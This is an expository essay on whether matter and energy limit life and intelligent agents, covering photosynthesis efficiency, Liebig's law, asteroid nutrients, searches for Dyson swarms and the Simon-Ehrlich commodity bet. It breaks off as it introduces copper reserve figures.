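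Much of the matter in plants is hardly alive. About 70 per cent of plant mass is stems and trunks, which are mostly wood with little chemical activity. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90 per cent of plant carbon as non-living.

Biomass, the mass of organisms alive at one time, is a poor guide to how much new matter they produce. Life on land has about 80 times the mass of life in the sea, yet plants and algae grow by roughly the same amount each year in both. Trees keep their carbon for decades, while the ocean's algae and other producers replace their entire mass in about a week. Living things build about 200 billion tonnes of new dry matter a year, enough to match the mass of the crust in little more than 100 million years, but nearly all of it comes from recycled material.

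### What people have built

The buildings, roads, machines and other objects people have made now weigh about as much as all living things do without their water. Elhacham and colleagues counted solid objects still in use, leaving out waste and the earth that miners and builders move aside. In 1900 these objects weighed 3 per cent as much as dry biomass. Their mass then doubled about every twenty years and passed that of dry biomass in 2020, give or take six years. By then people were adding 30 billion tonnes a year, which for each person is more than their body weight every week.

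Most of this mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. These materials come from rock, which is vastly more abundant than living matter, so people could build on this scale without running short. They have taken much more from other organisms to feed themselves. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that plant mass has halved since civilisation began, partly because farmers cleared forests, and that crops make up about 2 per cent of what remains. Humans and livestock now outweigh wild mammals by more than twenty to one.

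### How much sunlight life captures

Scientists estimate plant growth from satellite images and field measurements, usually in tonnes of carbon a year. *A miniaturized bionic ocean-battery mimicking the structure of marine microbial ecosystems* converts the ocean's share, 48.5 billion tonnes, into power. It assumes that carbon makes up half of dry matter and that each gram of dry matter holds 20,000 joules:

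2 × 48.5 × 10¹⁵ g × 20,000 J/g ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 6 × 10¹³ W,

or about 60 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). A widely used estimate for land, 56 billion tonnes of carbon, comes to about 70 TW by the same method. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, so plants and algae store about 0.1 per cent of it as new growth.

*How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (Kleidon, 2012) gives a higher figure, over 200 TW, for the usable energy that photosynthesis generates. Plants use part of this energy to maintain themselves, so not all of it goes into growth. Even this figure is less than 0.2 per cent of absorbed sunlight.

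Kleidon estimates that humans consume about 50 TW of usable energy. Roughly 30 TW is plant growth that people appropriate, and most of the rest is fuel. The 30 TW is uncertain because researchers disagree about what to count. A narrow definition includes only what people and their livestock eat or burn, while a broad one adds the growth lost when a farm or city replaces a forest. An often-cited 2007 estimate is about 20 TW, or about a quarter of the growth that land could support. By either estimate, people take a large part of the energy that life captures, though almost all sunlight just warms the planet.

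### Why life leaves most matter alone

Most rock is useless as food because it is already close to chemical equilibrium, the state in which no reaction can release more usable energy. Wood burns because its carbon and hydrogen can still combine with oxygen, but the silicon in quartz has already done so. Some minerals contain iron or sulphur that can still react, and certain microbes live on them, but the supply is small. Kleidon calculates that non-living processes generate less than 1 TW of chemical energy at the Earth's surface. BioNumbers' *Global carbon dioxide assimilation via anoxygenic photolithotrophy and chemolithotrophy* estimates that organisms running on chemical energy from inorganic matter take up about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year, less than a third of one per cent of what photosynthesis adds in growth. Most of the crust is also too hot for life. No known organism grows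 above 122 °C, and typical continental rock reaches that temperature within about five kilometres of the surface.

Where there is energy, organisms often lack a nutrient. Liebig's law, named after the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, holds that the scarcest nutrient relative to need sets the limit on growth:

maximum biomass = the smallest value of (supply of a nutrient ÷ amount needed per kilogram of biomass).

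Iron limits the growth of algae in large parts of the ocean, although it is one of the most common elements in Earth's crust. Seawater contains oxygen, which turns dissolved iron into rust-like particles that sink. Without enough iron, the algae cannot use all the nitrogen and phosphorus around them, and more of any other nutrient would not help them grow.

Oceanographers tested this explanation in 1995 by spreading about 450 kilograms of iron over some 70 square kilometres of the equatorial Pacific. Within days, chlorophyll, the green pigment of algae, rose almost thirtyfold. The algae also used up about half the nitrate, the main form of nitrogen in the water. A German and Indian team ran a similar experiment in the Southern Ocean in 2009, with much weaker results. Diatoms, the algae that had dominated earlier blooms, need dissolved silicon for their shells, and the water had almost none,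 even though silicon is the second most common element in Earth's crust. Once iron was no longer scarce, the lack of silicon limited growth, and small crustaceans ate much of the algae that did grow.

Photosynthesis can store only a small share of the energy in sunlight. Plants can use about half of that energy, most of it in visible light. Turning one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar takes at least eight photons, or particles of light, and the sugar stores about 29 per cent of their energy. This leaves about 14 per cent of the energy in sunlight, which reflection, respiration and a wasteful reaction with oxygen reduce to about 5 or 6 per cent over a growing season. *Life in the Cosmological Future* (Mautner, 2005) gives 1 to 5 per cent for farm fields and 8 per cent for sugar cane, though the sugar cane figure looks too high for a whole season in full sunlight.

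On average, photosynthesis captures only 0.1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Air and clouds absorb about a third of the energy before it can reach a leaf, and much of the rest falls on deserts, ice or nutrient-poor ocean. Shortages of water and nutrients therefore limit the total more than the chemistry of photosynthesis does.

Evolution also limits what organisms can use, because it works through small changes and natural selection tends to remove harmful ones, even if they would be useful in a later design. A lump of uranium half the size needed for a chain reaction gives almost no power, so a microbe could not evolve a nuclear reactor by improving a weaker version. Evolution can sometimes get around this obstacle, because a part can first evolve for another purpose and some harmless mutations spread by chance.

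A laboratory experiment shows how long organisms can leave a usable resource unused. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his colleagues in the United States have grown twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks with a little glucose and far more citrate. The bacteria could digest citrate but could not take it in when oxygen was present. For more than 31,000 generations, they used up the glucose every day and then starved, with the citrate still around them. Then one population evolved a way to absorb citrate and grew several times denser. When the team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in samples from later generations, so earlier mutations must have made it more likely. The other eleven populations still had not evolved the ability tens of thousands of generations later.

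### Growing organisms on meteorites

Asteroids would offer life much more matter, but how much life they could support depends on the same nutrients. Mautner tested whether organisms can grow on material from carbon-rich meteorites, which are probably similar to many asteroids. He heated samples in water at 120 °C for 15 minutes and measured the dissolved nutrients. He also grew bacteria, algae and plant tissue on meteorite material, and found it about as fertile as farm soil. Asparagus tissue grew on extracts from two meteorites even in light about 1/80 as strong as sunlight at Earth, similar to sunlight near Saturn.

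The experiments show that the material contains usable nutrients and doesn't poison these organisms. The cultures had air, added water and suitable temperatures, so the results don't show that anything could live on an asteroid.

Mautner then applied Liebig's law. A kilogram of the Murchison meteorite contains about 1 gram of nitrogen, while a kilogram of average living matter, including its water, contains about 17 grams. The meteorite's nitrogen is therefore enough for about 0.06 kilograms of living matter. But only 0.008 grams of that nitrogen dissolved in the hot-water test, which is enough for 0.0005 kilograms.

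He assumed that carbon-rich asteroids have a total mass of 10²² kilograms, about four times the mass of the entire asteroid belt. This gives 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of life from all their nitrogen, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸ kilograms from the dissolved part. The next table instead applies his measurements to the belt's actual mass, 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. This is still generous because it treats the whole belt as Murchison material.

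| What sets the limit | Living matter per kg of asteroid | Living matter from the whole belt | Multiple of life on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 1 kg | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 1.1 million |
| All the carbon | 0.16 kg | 3.8 × 10²⁰ kg | 170,000 |
| All the nitrogen | 0.06 kg | 1.4 × 10²⁰ kg | 65,000 |
| Phosphorus that dissolves | 0.0013 kg | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ kg | 1,400 |
| Nitrogen that dissolves | 0.00048 kg | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg | 500 |

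Counting nitrogen instead of total mass cuts the estimate by a factor of 17, and counting only the nitrogen that dissolves cuts it by a factor of about 2,000. The result is still 500 times all the life on Earth, so the asteroids remain a large source of material. But measuring a resource by its total mass can overstate what an agent could build from it by a factor of thousands.

With enough nitrogen, energy becomes the limit. Mautner calculates that comets, which he assumes have a total mass of 10²⁶ kilograms, could supply material for 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of life. But at 1,000 watts per kilogram, a rate that allows for an industrial society and losses in conversion, the sun's whole output would support only 4 × 10²³ kilograms. The comets' total mass is very uncertain, since most of them would be in the Oort cloud, a distant region where astronomers have never directly observed a comet.

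Losses would matter over long periods too. If organisms lost one part in 10,000 of their material each year, to space or to forms they could not reuse, even 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of life would shrink to the mass of a single bacterium in about 820,000 years. Life on Earth has lasted far longer because rivers, volcanoes and other natural processes return nutrients that would otherwise stay buried.

### Shortage beside unused matter

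Lenski's bacteria were short of food while most of the potential food in their flask went unused. Similar shortages occur throughout the living world. Trees shade each other while most sunlight falls elsewhere, and algae run out of iron even though Earth's core is made mostly of it. In another work, Kleidon points out that farming land more intensively leaves less energy for other species. Those species cannot make up the loss by using the sunlight that warms bare rock.

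Unused matter does not show that an agent is free of material limits. The agent may lack the means to reach or process the matter, or no method could make the matter useful to it. Citrate was an example of the first case until the bacteria evolved the ability to use it. Quartz is an example of the second, at least as a chemical fuel. An observer who measured only what was left over could not distinguish the two cases. The absence of visible industry around other stars is just as ambiguous.

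### Whether an intelligent agent could redesign its chemistry

Defenders of the argument for abundance can reply that an intelligent agent, unlike a bacterium, can plan a machine that is useless until it is finished and can change which elements it needs.

Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it directly and depend on a few kinds of microbes to convert it. Since the 1910s, factories have made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and roughly half the world's people now eat food grown with the resulting fertiliser. Extracting all of an asteroid's nitrogen, instead of only what dissolves in hot water, would let it support up to 125 times as much living matter. Nitrogen would still limit the total unless an intelligent agent found more of it or needed less.

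Changing what a living body is made of is much harder. In 2010 a team reported a bacterium that could apparently grow using arsenic instead of phosphorus, but other laboratories found that it still needed phosphorus, and the journal *Science* retracted the paper in 2025. People can, however, avoid some of the inefficiency of photosynthesis. The Finnish company Solar Foods grows edible bacteria on carbon dioxide and on hydrogen made with electricity. These bacteria also need nitrogen and phosphorus, and the company designed its first factory to produce only about 160 tonnes of protein a year.

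Machines can be built from a wider range of materials than living things can. Oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron make up nearly nine-tenths of the crust, and most of a solar panel or a building can consist of them. But Liebig's law still applies, so the scarcest essential ingredient limits how many machines can be built. Most solar panels also contain silver, and their silicon usually contains a trace of phosphorus. An agent can escape this limit by redesigning its machines only if it can make everything essential from common elements. People already do this for bulk materials such as concrete, but no one has built a complete industry that way.

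Redesign could even turn ordinary rock into a source of energy. Rock can release little energy through chemical reactions, but it can release much more through nuclear ones. A tonne of average crust contains about 3 grams of uranium and 10 grams of thorium. Splitting all of those atoms would release as much energy as burning nearly 40 tonnes of coal, or roughly 700 times the energy needed to melt the rock. An agent would have to extract the metals from rock that contains far less of them than the ores mined today. It would also need breeder reactors, which turn the common forms of uranium and thorium into fuel. Only a few of these reactors exist.

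## Searches for civilisations that use whole stars

Life on Earth uses only a tiny part of the sun's light, and an agent that could build in space might capture far more. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded a star with light collectors. Most writers now imagine a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors in orbit, because no known material is strong enough for a single rigid shell. Finding a swarm would prove that agents can use matter and energy on this scale, but a failed search is harder to interpret because there may be no other civilisations to build one.

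### How captured starlight would show

Nearly all the light a swarm captures becomes waste heat, and the swarm warms until it radiates heat as fast as it takes in light. The star therefore looks dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

The swarm's temperature determines how far into the infrared it shines. The radiation from a warm, dark object is strongest at a wavelength of about

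λ = 2,900 / T micrometres,

where T is the temperature in kelvin. For the sun's surface, at 5,800 K, this is 0.5 micrometres, which is visible light. For a swarm at 300 K it is about 10 micrometres. To radiate the sun's whole output at that temperature, a shell would need a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the sun.

A swarm's infrared glow is much easier to notice than the dimming of its star. If a swarm at 300 K captured a tenth of the light of a sun-like star, the star would look 10 per cent dimmer, which is within the normal variation between similar stars. But at 12 micrometres, where such stars emit very little, the star and swarm together would be about 60 times as bright as the star alone.

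Dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared, so a glow of this kind can't prove that a civilisation built anything. Wright and colleagues concede that astronomers would have to rule out every natural explanation, which they might never finish doing.

### The search in other galaxies

Whether to search single stars or whole galaxies depends on how fast civilisations spread. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a spacefaring civilisation would fill the Milky Way in far less time than the galaxy has existed. Since there are no extraterrestrials on Earth, he concluded that humans are the first such species in the galaxy.

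Wright and colleagues support Hart's claim about speed. The fastest probes people have launched out of the solar system travel at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a probe would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a billion years, about a tenth of the galaxy's age. They see no reason probes could not travel at least ten times faster. If Hart is right, most galaxies contain either no spacefaring civilisation or one that has spread everywhere, and other galaxies are the best place to look. If he is wrong, civilisations in the Milky Way may be using a few stars each, and a search of nearby stars is more likely to succeed.

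The Ĝ search, which Wright and colleagues designed, tested the first possibility with images from WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope. Roger Griffith, Wright and others published the main result in 2015. They surveyed about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the galaxy's starlight into waste heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared glow was strong enough that the share could be above 50 per cent. One of these was Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and new stars. Dust probably explains the glow of most of the others too.

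Radio observations provided a further check, because galaxies that are forming many stars are bright in both infrared and radio waves, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. Later in 2015, Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at Manchester, examined 93 of the survey's most unusual sources and found that their infrared and radio brightness generally rose together, as expected if the infrared came from star formation.

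The result suggests that fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 has a civilisation using over 85 per cent of its starlight. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 would contain three such galaxies on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent. The limit on smaller shares is much weaker, because dust in an ordinary spiral galaxy already turns about a third of the starlight into infrared. A civilisation that used a tenth of a galaxy's light, the output of billions of stars, could easily go unnoticed.

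### Seven candidates from five million stars

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial swarms around single stars in the Milky Way. In its first paper, in 2022, the team examined over 100 million stars and set upper limits on how many could have swarms. In the most favourable case, the limit was about one star in 100,000. The true share could be zero, because the team counted every star with the right infrared colours, including those with natural dust.

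Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then looked for individual candidates. They combined WISE data with visible-light measurements and distances from the European satellite Gaia, and with near-infrared measurements from a ground-based survey. They compared each star with 220,745 models of stars inside swarms. The modelled swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and captured at least a tenth of their star's light. The table shows how many stars passed each test.

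| Test | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years and in all three catalogues | about 5 million |
| Clean detections by WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness within 0.2 magnitudes (about 20 per cent) of a swarm model | 11,243 |
| Not inside a dusty nebula, according to an image classifier | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, strong variability, unreliable distance or a blurred shape | 5,137 |
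| Infrared signal over 3.5 times the noise in both bands | 368 |
| No problem visible when the team inspected the images | 7 |

Of the 361 stars that failed the last test, 328 had another source blended into the image. All seven that passed are M dwarfs, the small, cool, dim type that accounts for most stars in the galaxy. Natural dust was a poor explanation because M dwarfs rarely have that much dust unless they are young.

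In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) checked whether these might be young stars after all. They used brightness and colour to work out the masses, sizes and surface gravities of the seven stars and three similar ones with weaker infrared signals, and found nothing unusual. They also took spectra of five of the ten. Four showed none of the hydrogen emission that gas falling onto a young star would produce, and the fifth showed only as much as an ordinary active M dwarf. The stars were normal, so the infrared had to come from something around or behind them.

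### What was behind the stars

WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, or about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A distant galaxy almost directly behind a star would therefore appear to be part of the star. The galaxies most likely to cause this confusion are dust-covered ones with a giant black hole swallowing matter at the centre, because the dust hides their visible light but glows strongly in the infrared.

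In 2024 a team at Manchester found radio sources near candidates A, B and G. Ordinary M dwarfs seldom emit detectable radio waves, but black holes at the centres of galaxies often do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) describes the sharper view of G that the same team got with widely spaced radio telescopes. The radio waves came from a background galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and the infrared was centred on the galaxy too.

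Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, applied the same position test to the remaining stars. They used Gaia to work out where each star was when WISE observed it, measured how far the infrared glow was from that point, and searched deeper images for faint neighbours. Candidates B and C showed strong signs of a galaxy about 3 arcseconds away, but candidate D showed no clear sign of one.

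The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared images, observed D and E in 2025. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported that each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky. A swarm at about 180 K would be so close to its star that the swarm and star would look like a single point. At 15 micrometres, only about 2 per cent of the combined light of star D and its neighbouring galaxy comes from the star. After the team separated the sources, neither star showed any sign of extra infrared.

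The next table gives the evidence on the seven as of July 2026. The third column, from Korn and colleagues, is the share of each star's light that a swarm would have to capture to explain the infrared.

| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Share captured, if a swarm | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Radio source in almost the same line of sight, probably a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 7% | Radio source where the infrared is centred, about 3 arcseconds away |
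| C | 720 | 14% | Faint object, probably a galaxy, where the infrared is centred |
| D | 690 | 16% | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | 900 | 8% | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | 860 | 17% | Slight shift in position, but no galaxy identified |
| G | 820 | 13% | Galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |

The figure for F is doubtful, since Suazo and colleagues had put it at 3 per cent. F has the least evidence against it of any candidate, but that means little, because the archives had shown even less against D until the Webb telescope revealed a galaxy. A lack of detected radio waves doesn't rule out a galaxy either, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known galaxies of the suspected type.

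Suazo and colleagues had thought chance alignments could explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a galaxy with the right infrared colours within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected in both bands, which gives two or three alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars in both bands only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. This is an overestimate, since many of the galaxies would be visible at other wavelengths and their stars would fail the later tests.

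Explaining all seven candidates would require about one suitable galaxy for every two square degrees of sky. That is about 16 times the density found in an existing count of the suspected type, but the count covers brighter galaxies than most of those behind the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues think fainter ones could easily be common enough. So Project Hephaistos has not found a convincing swarm, though no one has ruled out all seven candidates.

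### What the searches could miss

The five million stars searched are at most one in 20,000 of the stars in the Milky Way. The search would also have missed some swarms around them. Suazo and colleagues rejected any star with a confusing neighbour. They also rejected stars that vary strongly in brightness, which would exclude a swarm with very large panels. They searched only ordinary stars, although other writers have proposed building collectors around white dwarfs, pulsars and black holes. Their models did not cover compact swarms hotter than 700 K.

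Cold swarms are even harder to find. A swarm at 50 K would shine mostly at about 58 micrometres, far beyond the longest wavelength WISE could detect. An agent might want a cold swarm because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so each joule could erase six times as many bits at 50 K as at 300 K. But radiated power falls with the fourth power of temperature, so the colder swarm would need about 1,300 times the area, and therefore far more material, to radiate the same heat.

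A civilisation cannot hide the energy it captures by using it efficiently, because the energy still turns into heat. But a more efficient civilisation could achieve its aims with less energy, and one that computed near the physical limits might need so little starlight that no survey would detect it. These searches measure how much power a civilisation uses, which may be small even if it does a great deal of thinking.

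These searches also miss matter that a civilisation stores instead of burning. Hydrogen stored as fuel gives off no waste heat, and a civilisation that lived on gas between the galaxies would leave the stars unchanged. They could also miss some energy if a civilisation beamed it away from Earth.

Light from other galaxies also takes time to arrive, so a galaxy 300 million light-years away looks as it did 300 million years ago. That delay is about 2 per cent of the age of the universe, so it matters little for the nearer galaxies. It matters much more for galaxies billions of light-years away, where a civilisation could have put every star to use since the light left.

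### Four explanations for finding nothing

The number of civilisations that a search should find can be written as a product:

number found = N × c × w × s.

N is the number of technological civilisations that have arisen in the region, c is the share of them that can capture starlight on a large scale, w is the share of those that choose to, and s is the share of those whose waste heat the search could detect by now. Finding nothing shows that the product of these four factors is small, but not which factor makes it small. The factor c matters most for whether humans could use such resources.

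The number of other civilisations, N, may be close to zero. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that people expect other civilisations because they multiply single best guesses for uncertain quantities. In a simple example, intelligent life requires nine conditions. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of being met, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. If each chance is instead unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 in 10, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time because several of the chances turn out low together.

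"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on the scientific literature and current knowledge to estimate the probability that humans are alone. It gives 53 to 99.6 per cent for the Milky Way and 39 to 85 per cent for the observable universe. These figures depend heavily on how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, about which there is almost no evidence. If humans are alone, the matter around other stars is unclaimed, and the fact that it is unused is not evidence about whether agents can use it, since nobody has tried.

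Another possibility is that s is small because the civilisations that expand do so almost as fast as light. Suppose one starts out at a distance d and spreads at speed v, and its effects become visible only after a time T. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, observers would see it coming for

d/v − d/c₀ − T,

where c₀ is the speed of light. At 90 per cent of light speed and a distance of a billion light-years, the warning would last 111 million years if the effects were visible at once, and 11 million if they took 100 million years to appear. At 99 per cent of light speed, the same delay would mean no warning at all. Olson reaches the same conclusion with a model that includes cosmic expansion.

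In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. In their model, each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A share of that size would give humans at most about 1 in 670 of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. On this view, the idle matter is usable, but most of it will go to other civilisations.

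If c is zero, because something makes the project impossible, the idle matter counts directly against the argument for abundance. No known law of physics rules out a swarm, but upkeep might be a serious problem. In 2025 the astronomer Brian Lacki argued that once the guidance systems of a dense swarm began to fail, its collectors would smash into one another and the debris would destroy the rest. That would explain why there are no abandoned swarms, but such collisions would not stop an agent that kept making repairs.

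Unless many civilisations have tried to use whole stars, the searches do not support the claim that it is impossible. If 1,000 had tried and all had failed, the chance of success would probably be below 0.3 per cent per attempt. If none had tried, the lack of successes would not be evidence of impossibility. Nobody knows how many have tried.

Finally, w may be small. Civilisations may stop growing, prefer to stay at home, or wait for a colder universe, when they could do more with each joule. Wright and colleagues object that such explanations have to hold for every civilisation, and they call the assumption that all would behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". Olson adds that expansion could need few resources, perhaps only one self-copying probe with good instructions. If so, even a minority could start it. Wright and colleagues' objection is strong if there are millions of civilisations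 but weak if there are three, since three might well make the same choice.

If advanced civilisations can use stars but don't want to, that suggests they already have enough. This would support the view that supply does not limit agents, but only for agents whose wants stop growing. It would also count against Wright and colleagues' prediction that intelligent life overcomes every limit except energy and then seeks more of it.

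### Where observers can arise

The fact that no one has used up the solar system is weaker evidence than it seems that civilisations which do this are rare. If one had taken the Earth apart a billion years ago, humans would never have evolved. People who evolved here were therefore certain to find the planet intact, whether such civilisations are common or rare elsewhere, so its survival is not evidence for either possibility.

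Wright and colleagues note that the same may apply to the whole Milky Way. Perhaps a species like ours can arise only in a galaxy that nobody has filled, even if most galaxies are full. They point out that astronomers can test this by looking at other galaxies. A civilisation that had captured all the starlight of a galaxy 300 million light-years away, and stayed there, would not have prevented humans from evolving. The Ĝ survey found no such galaxies, which is evidence that such civilisations are rare.

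The survey provides much less evidence about civilisations that spread between galaxies at nearly the speed of light. They would reach the Earth soon after their light did, so only observers living in that short interval would see them. Nearly all other observers who could evolve would see no sign of them.

Hanson and colleagues use this selection effect to explain why humans exist so early. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years. If their planets can support life, and if advanced life evolves only after several very unlikely steps, over 99 per cent of it should appear later than now. Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations set a deadline, because they will fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers. In that case, the unused matter that humans see is typical only of the period in which observers like them can arise. But flares from small stars may strip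 their planets of air. If those planets are mostly lifeless, humans are not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain when they appeared.

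## What prices and reserves show about running out

Searches of the sky have found no other civilisation, so human history is the only long record of an intelligent agent using up its resources. That record includes prices and reserves. Reserves are the deposits that mining companies have found and could mine at a profit.

Miners usually dig the richest and most convenient deposits first. As these run down, producing each tonne of metal takes more rock and energy. This raises the cost of metal, while better techniques lower it. Econbrowser's *Commodity prices and resource scarcity* describes the same opposing effects in farming. Thomas Malthus expected food to run short as more people worked a fixed amount of land, but machines and other technical progress prevented this.

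Prices can therefore indicate whether skill in extraction has improved faster than good deposits have been depleted, but not how much is left. They are a noisy indicator even of skill, because business cycles, cartels, speculation and political upheaval also move them, as Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) point out in *Luck or Skill?*

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 Julian Simon, the economist who called human ingenuity the ultimate resource, offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would outrun supplies, accepted with two colleagues. Simon let them choose the materials and the period, and they picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over the ten years from September 1980. On paper they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the basket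 cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would.

The real prices of all five metals fell. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent, copper by around 20 per cent, and nickel and chromium by only a little. Ehrlich lost the bet and posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

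Our World in Data treats the $576.07 as the fall in the value of the $1,000 basket, or 58 per cent, but the falls it lists for the separate metals are too small to average that much. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* puts the fall after inflation at 36 per cent. This fits the cheque if the $576.07 was in 1990 dollars, because the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580 by then, and 36 per cent of that is about $569.

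Part of the result had little to do with ingenuity, since tin fell so far largely because an international cartel that had propped up its price ran out of money in 1985. But Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would also have won with a basket of 42 commodities, so he was not just lucky in Ehrlich's choice of metals. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon profited if Ehrlich's basket lost value. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) quotes their advice that Simon should have insisted on including as many resources as possible, since the price of one metal can easily move against the general trend.

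### Running the bet again

Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel and colleagues replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007, again buying equal amounts of the five metals by value, and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. The period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst of the 98 for Ehrlich. HumanProgress replayed the bet with prices in hours of work instead of dollars, and Simon came out ahead. Our World in Data compared each metal's price at the start and end of each calendar decade.

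| Replay | Prices in | Periods | Share won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Real dollars | Ten years, 1900–2007 | 39% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Real dollars | Twenty-five years, 1900–2007 | 41% |
| Our World in Data | Real dollars | Calendar decades since 1900, one metal at a time | About half |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work | Ten years, 1900–2019 | 54% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work | The same, leaving out years of war | 70% |

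The last row is the least convincing. The original bet had a clause cancelling it if the United States was at war on the closing date, but HumanProgress counts the "War on Terror" as a war, which removes years after 2001 when demand from China was pushing metal prices up.

The result of any ten-year bet on metal prices depends mostly on whether the first year fell in a boom, so changing the start date can reverse the result for the same metals. The blog Steamthing (2006) calculates that if the bet had run from 1955 to 1980, Simon would have owed Ehrlich $556.50 in 1990 dollars, almost exactly what Ehrlich actually paid him. Had it run on to 2005, Simon would have won, but less than a third of what he actually did. Kirchner finds that copper in 2024 was cheaper in real terms than in 1900 but more expensive than in 1980.

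### The long price series

Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, follows 42 commodities, from grain and meat to metals and fuels, between 1850 and 2023. By 2023, his index of real prices had risen 41 per cent since 1900 (0.28 per cent a year), 47 per cent since 1950 and 16 per cent since 1975. Kirchner extends the same data by a year and finds the index lower in 2024 than in 1980, so starting in 1980 instead of 1975 turns the rise into a fall.

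The measured trend also depends on the end date. Econlib cites two older studies, ending in 1999 and 2003, that found real prices falling by about 1 per cent and 0.8 per cent a year. Prices were near a low point in the late 1990s, before China's industrialisation drove them up. The choice of weights matters even more. For his figure of 41 per cent, Jacks weighted each commodity by the value of its production in 1975. In an earlier article, he used weights from 2011, which count commodities that had become valuable by then more heavily, and found a rise of 245 per cent since 1900.

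Most large swings in commodity prices seem to come from changes in demand rather than exhausted mines. Jacks and Stuermer studied 15 commodities from 1870 to 2015 in *Drivers of commodity price booms and busts in the long run*. They concluded that surges in demand from industrialising countries drove much of the variation in prices, while supply disruptions mattered less over time.

The trend also depends on how people produce the material. The engineer and writer Brian Potter reviewed more than a hundred commodities in *Do Commodities Get Cheaper Over Time?* (2026). In a passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily reprints, he suggests that prices tend to fall where production resembles manufacturing, with repetitive steps that producers can keep improving and supply that is easy to expand. His extreme example is industrial diamonds, whose price fell 99.9 per cent between 1900 and 2021 because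 manufacturers learned to make them.

### Prices in hours of work

HumanProgress divides the money price of the five metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers:

time price = price in dollars ÷ pay in dollars per hour.

Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose about 30-fold and hourly pay about 236-fold, so the time price fell to 30/236 of its old level, a drop of 87 per cent. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny 2023) cites a similar calculation for 50 commodities, whose time price fell 72 per cent for the average person in the world between 1980 and 2018.

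American consumer prices also rose about 30-fold between 1900 and 2019. So the real price of the five metals hardly changed, and nearly all of the fall in their time price comes from higher pay. Even Jacks's rising index would have fallen by around four-fifths if it were measured in hours of work.

Both kinds of series are correct, but they measure different things. A series in hours shows how much metal an hour of labour buys, which has clearly risen. A series in real dollars compares the price of metal with the prices of everything else people buy. When a metal's real price is flat, mining has improved about as fast as the rest of the economy, despite poorer deposits. In that case skill has outpaced depletion, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, according to Our World in Data.

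### Copper since 1970

Reserves follow a similar pattern. The 2025 figures come from *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the latest US Geological Survey summary, and the others come from the agency's earlier statistics. The last column divides each year's reserves by that year's output.

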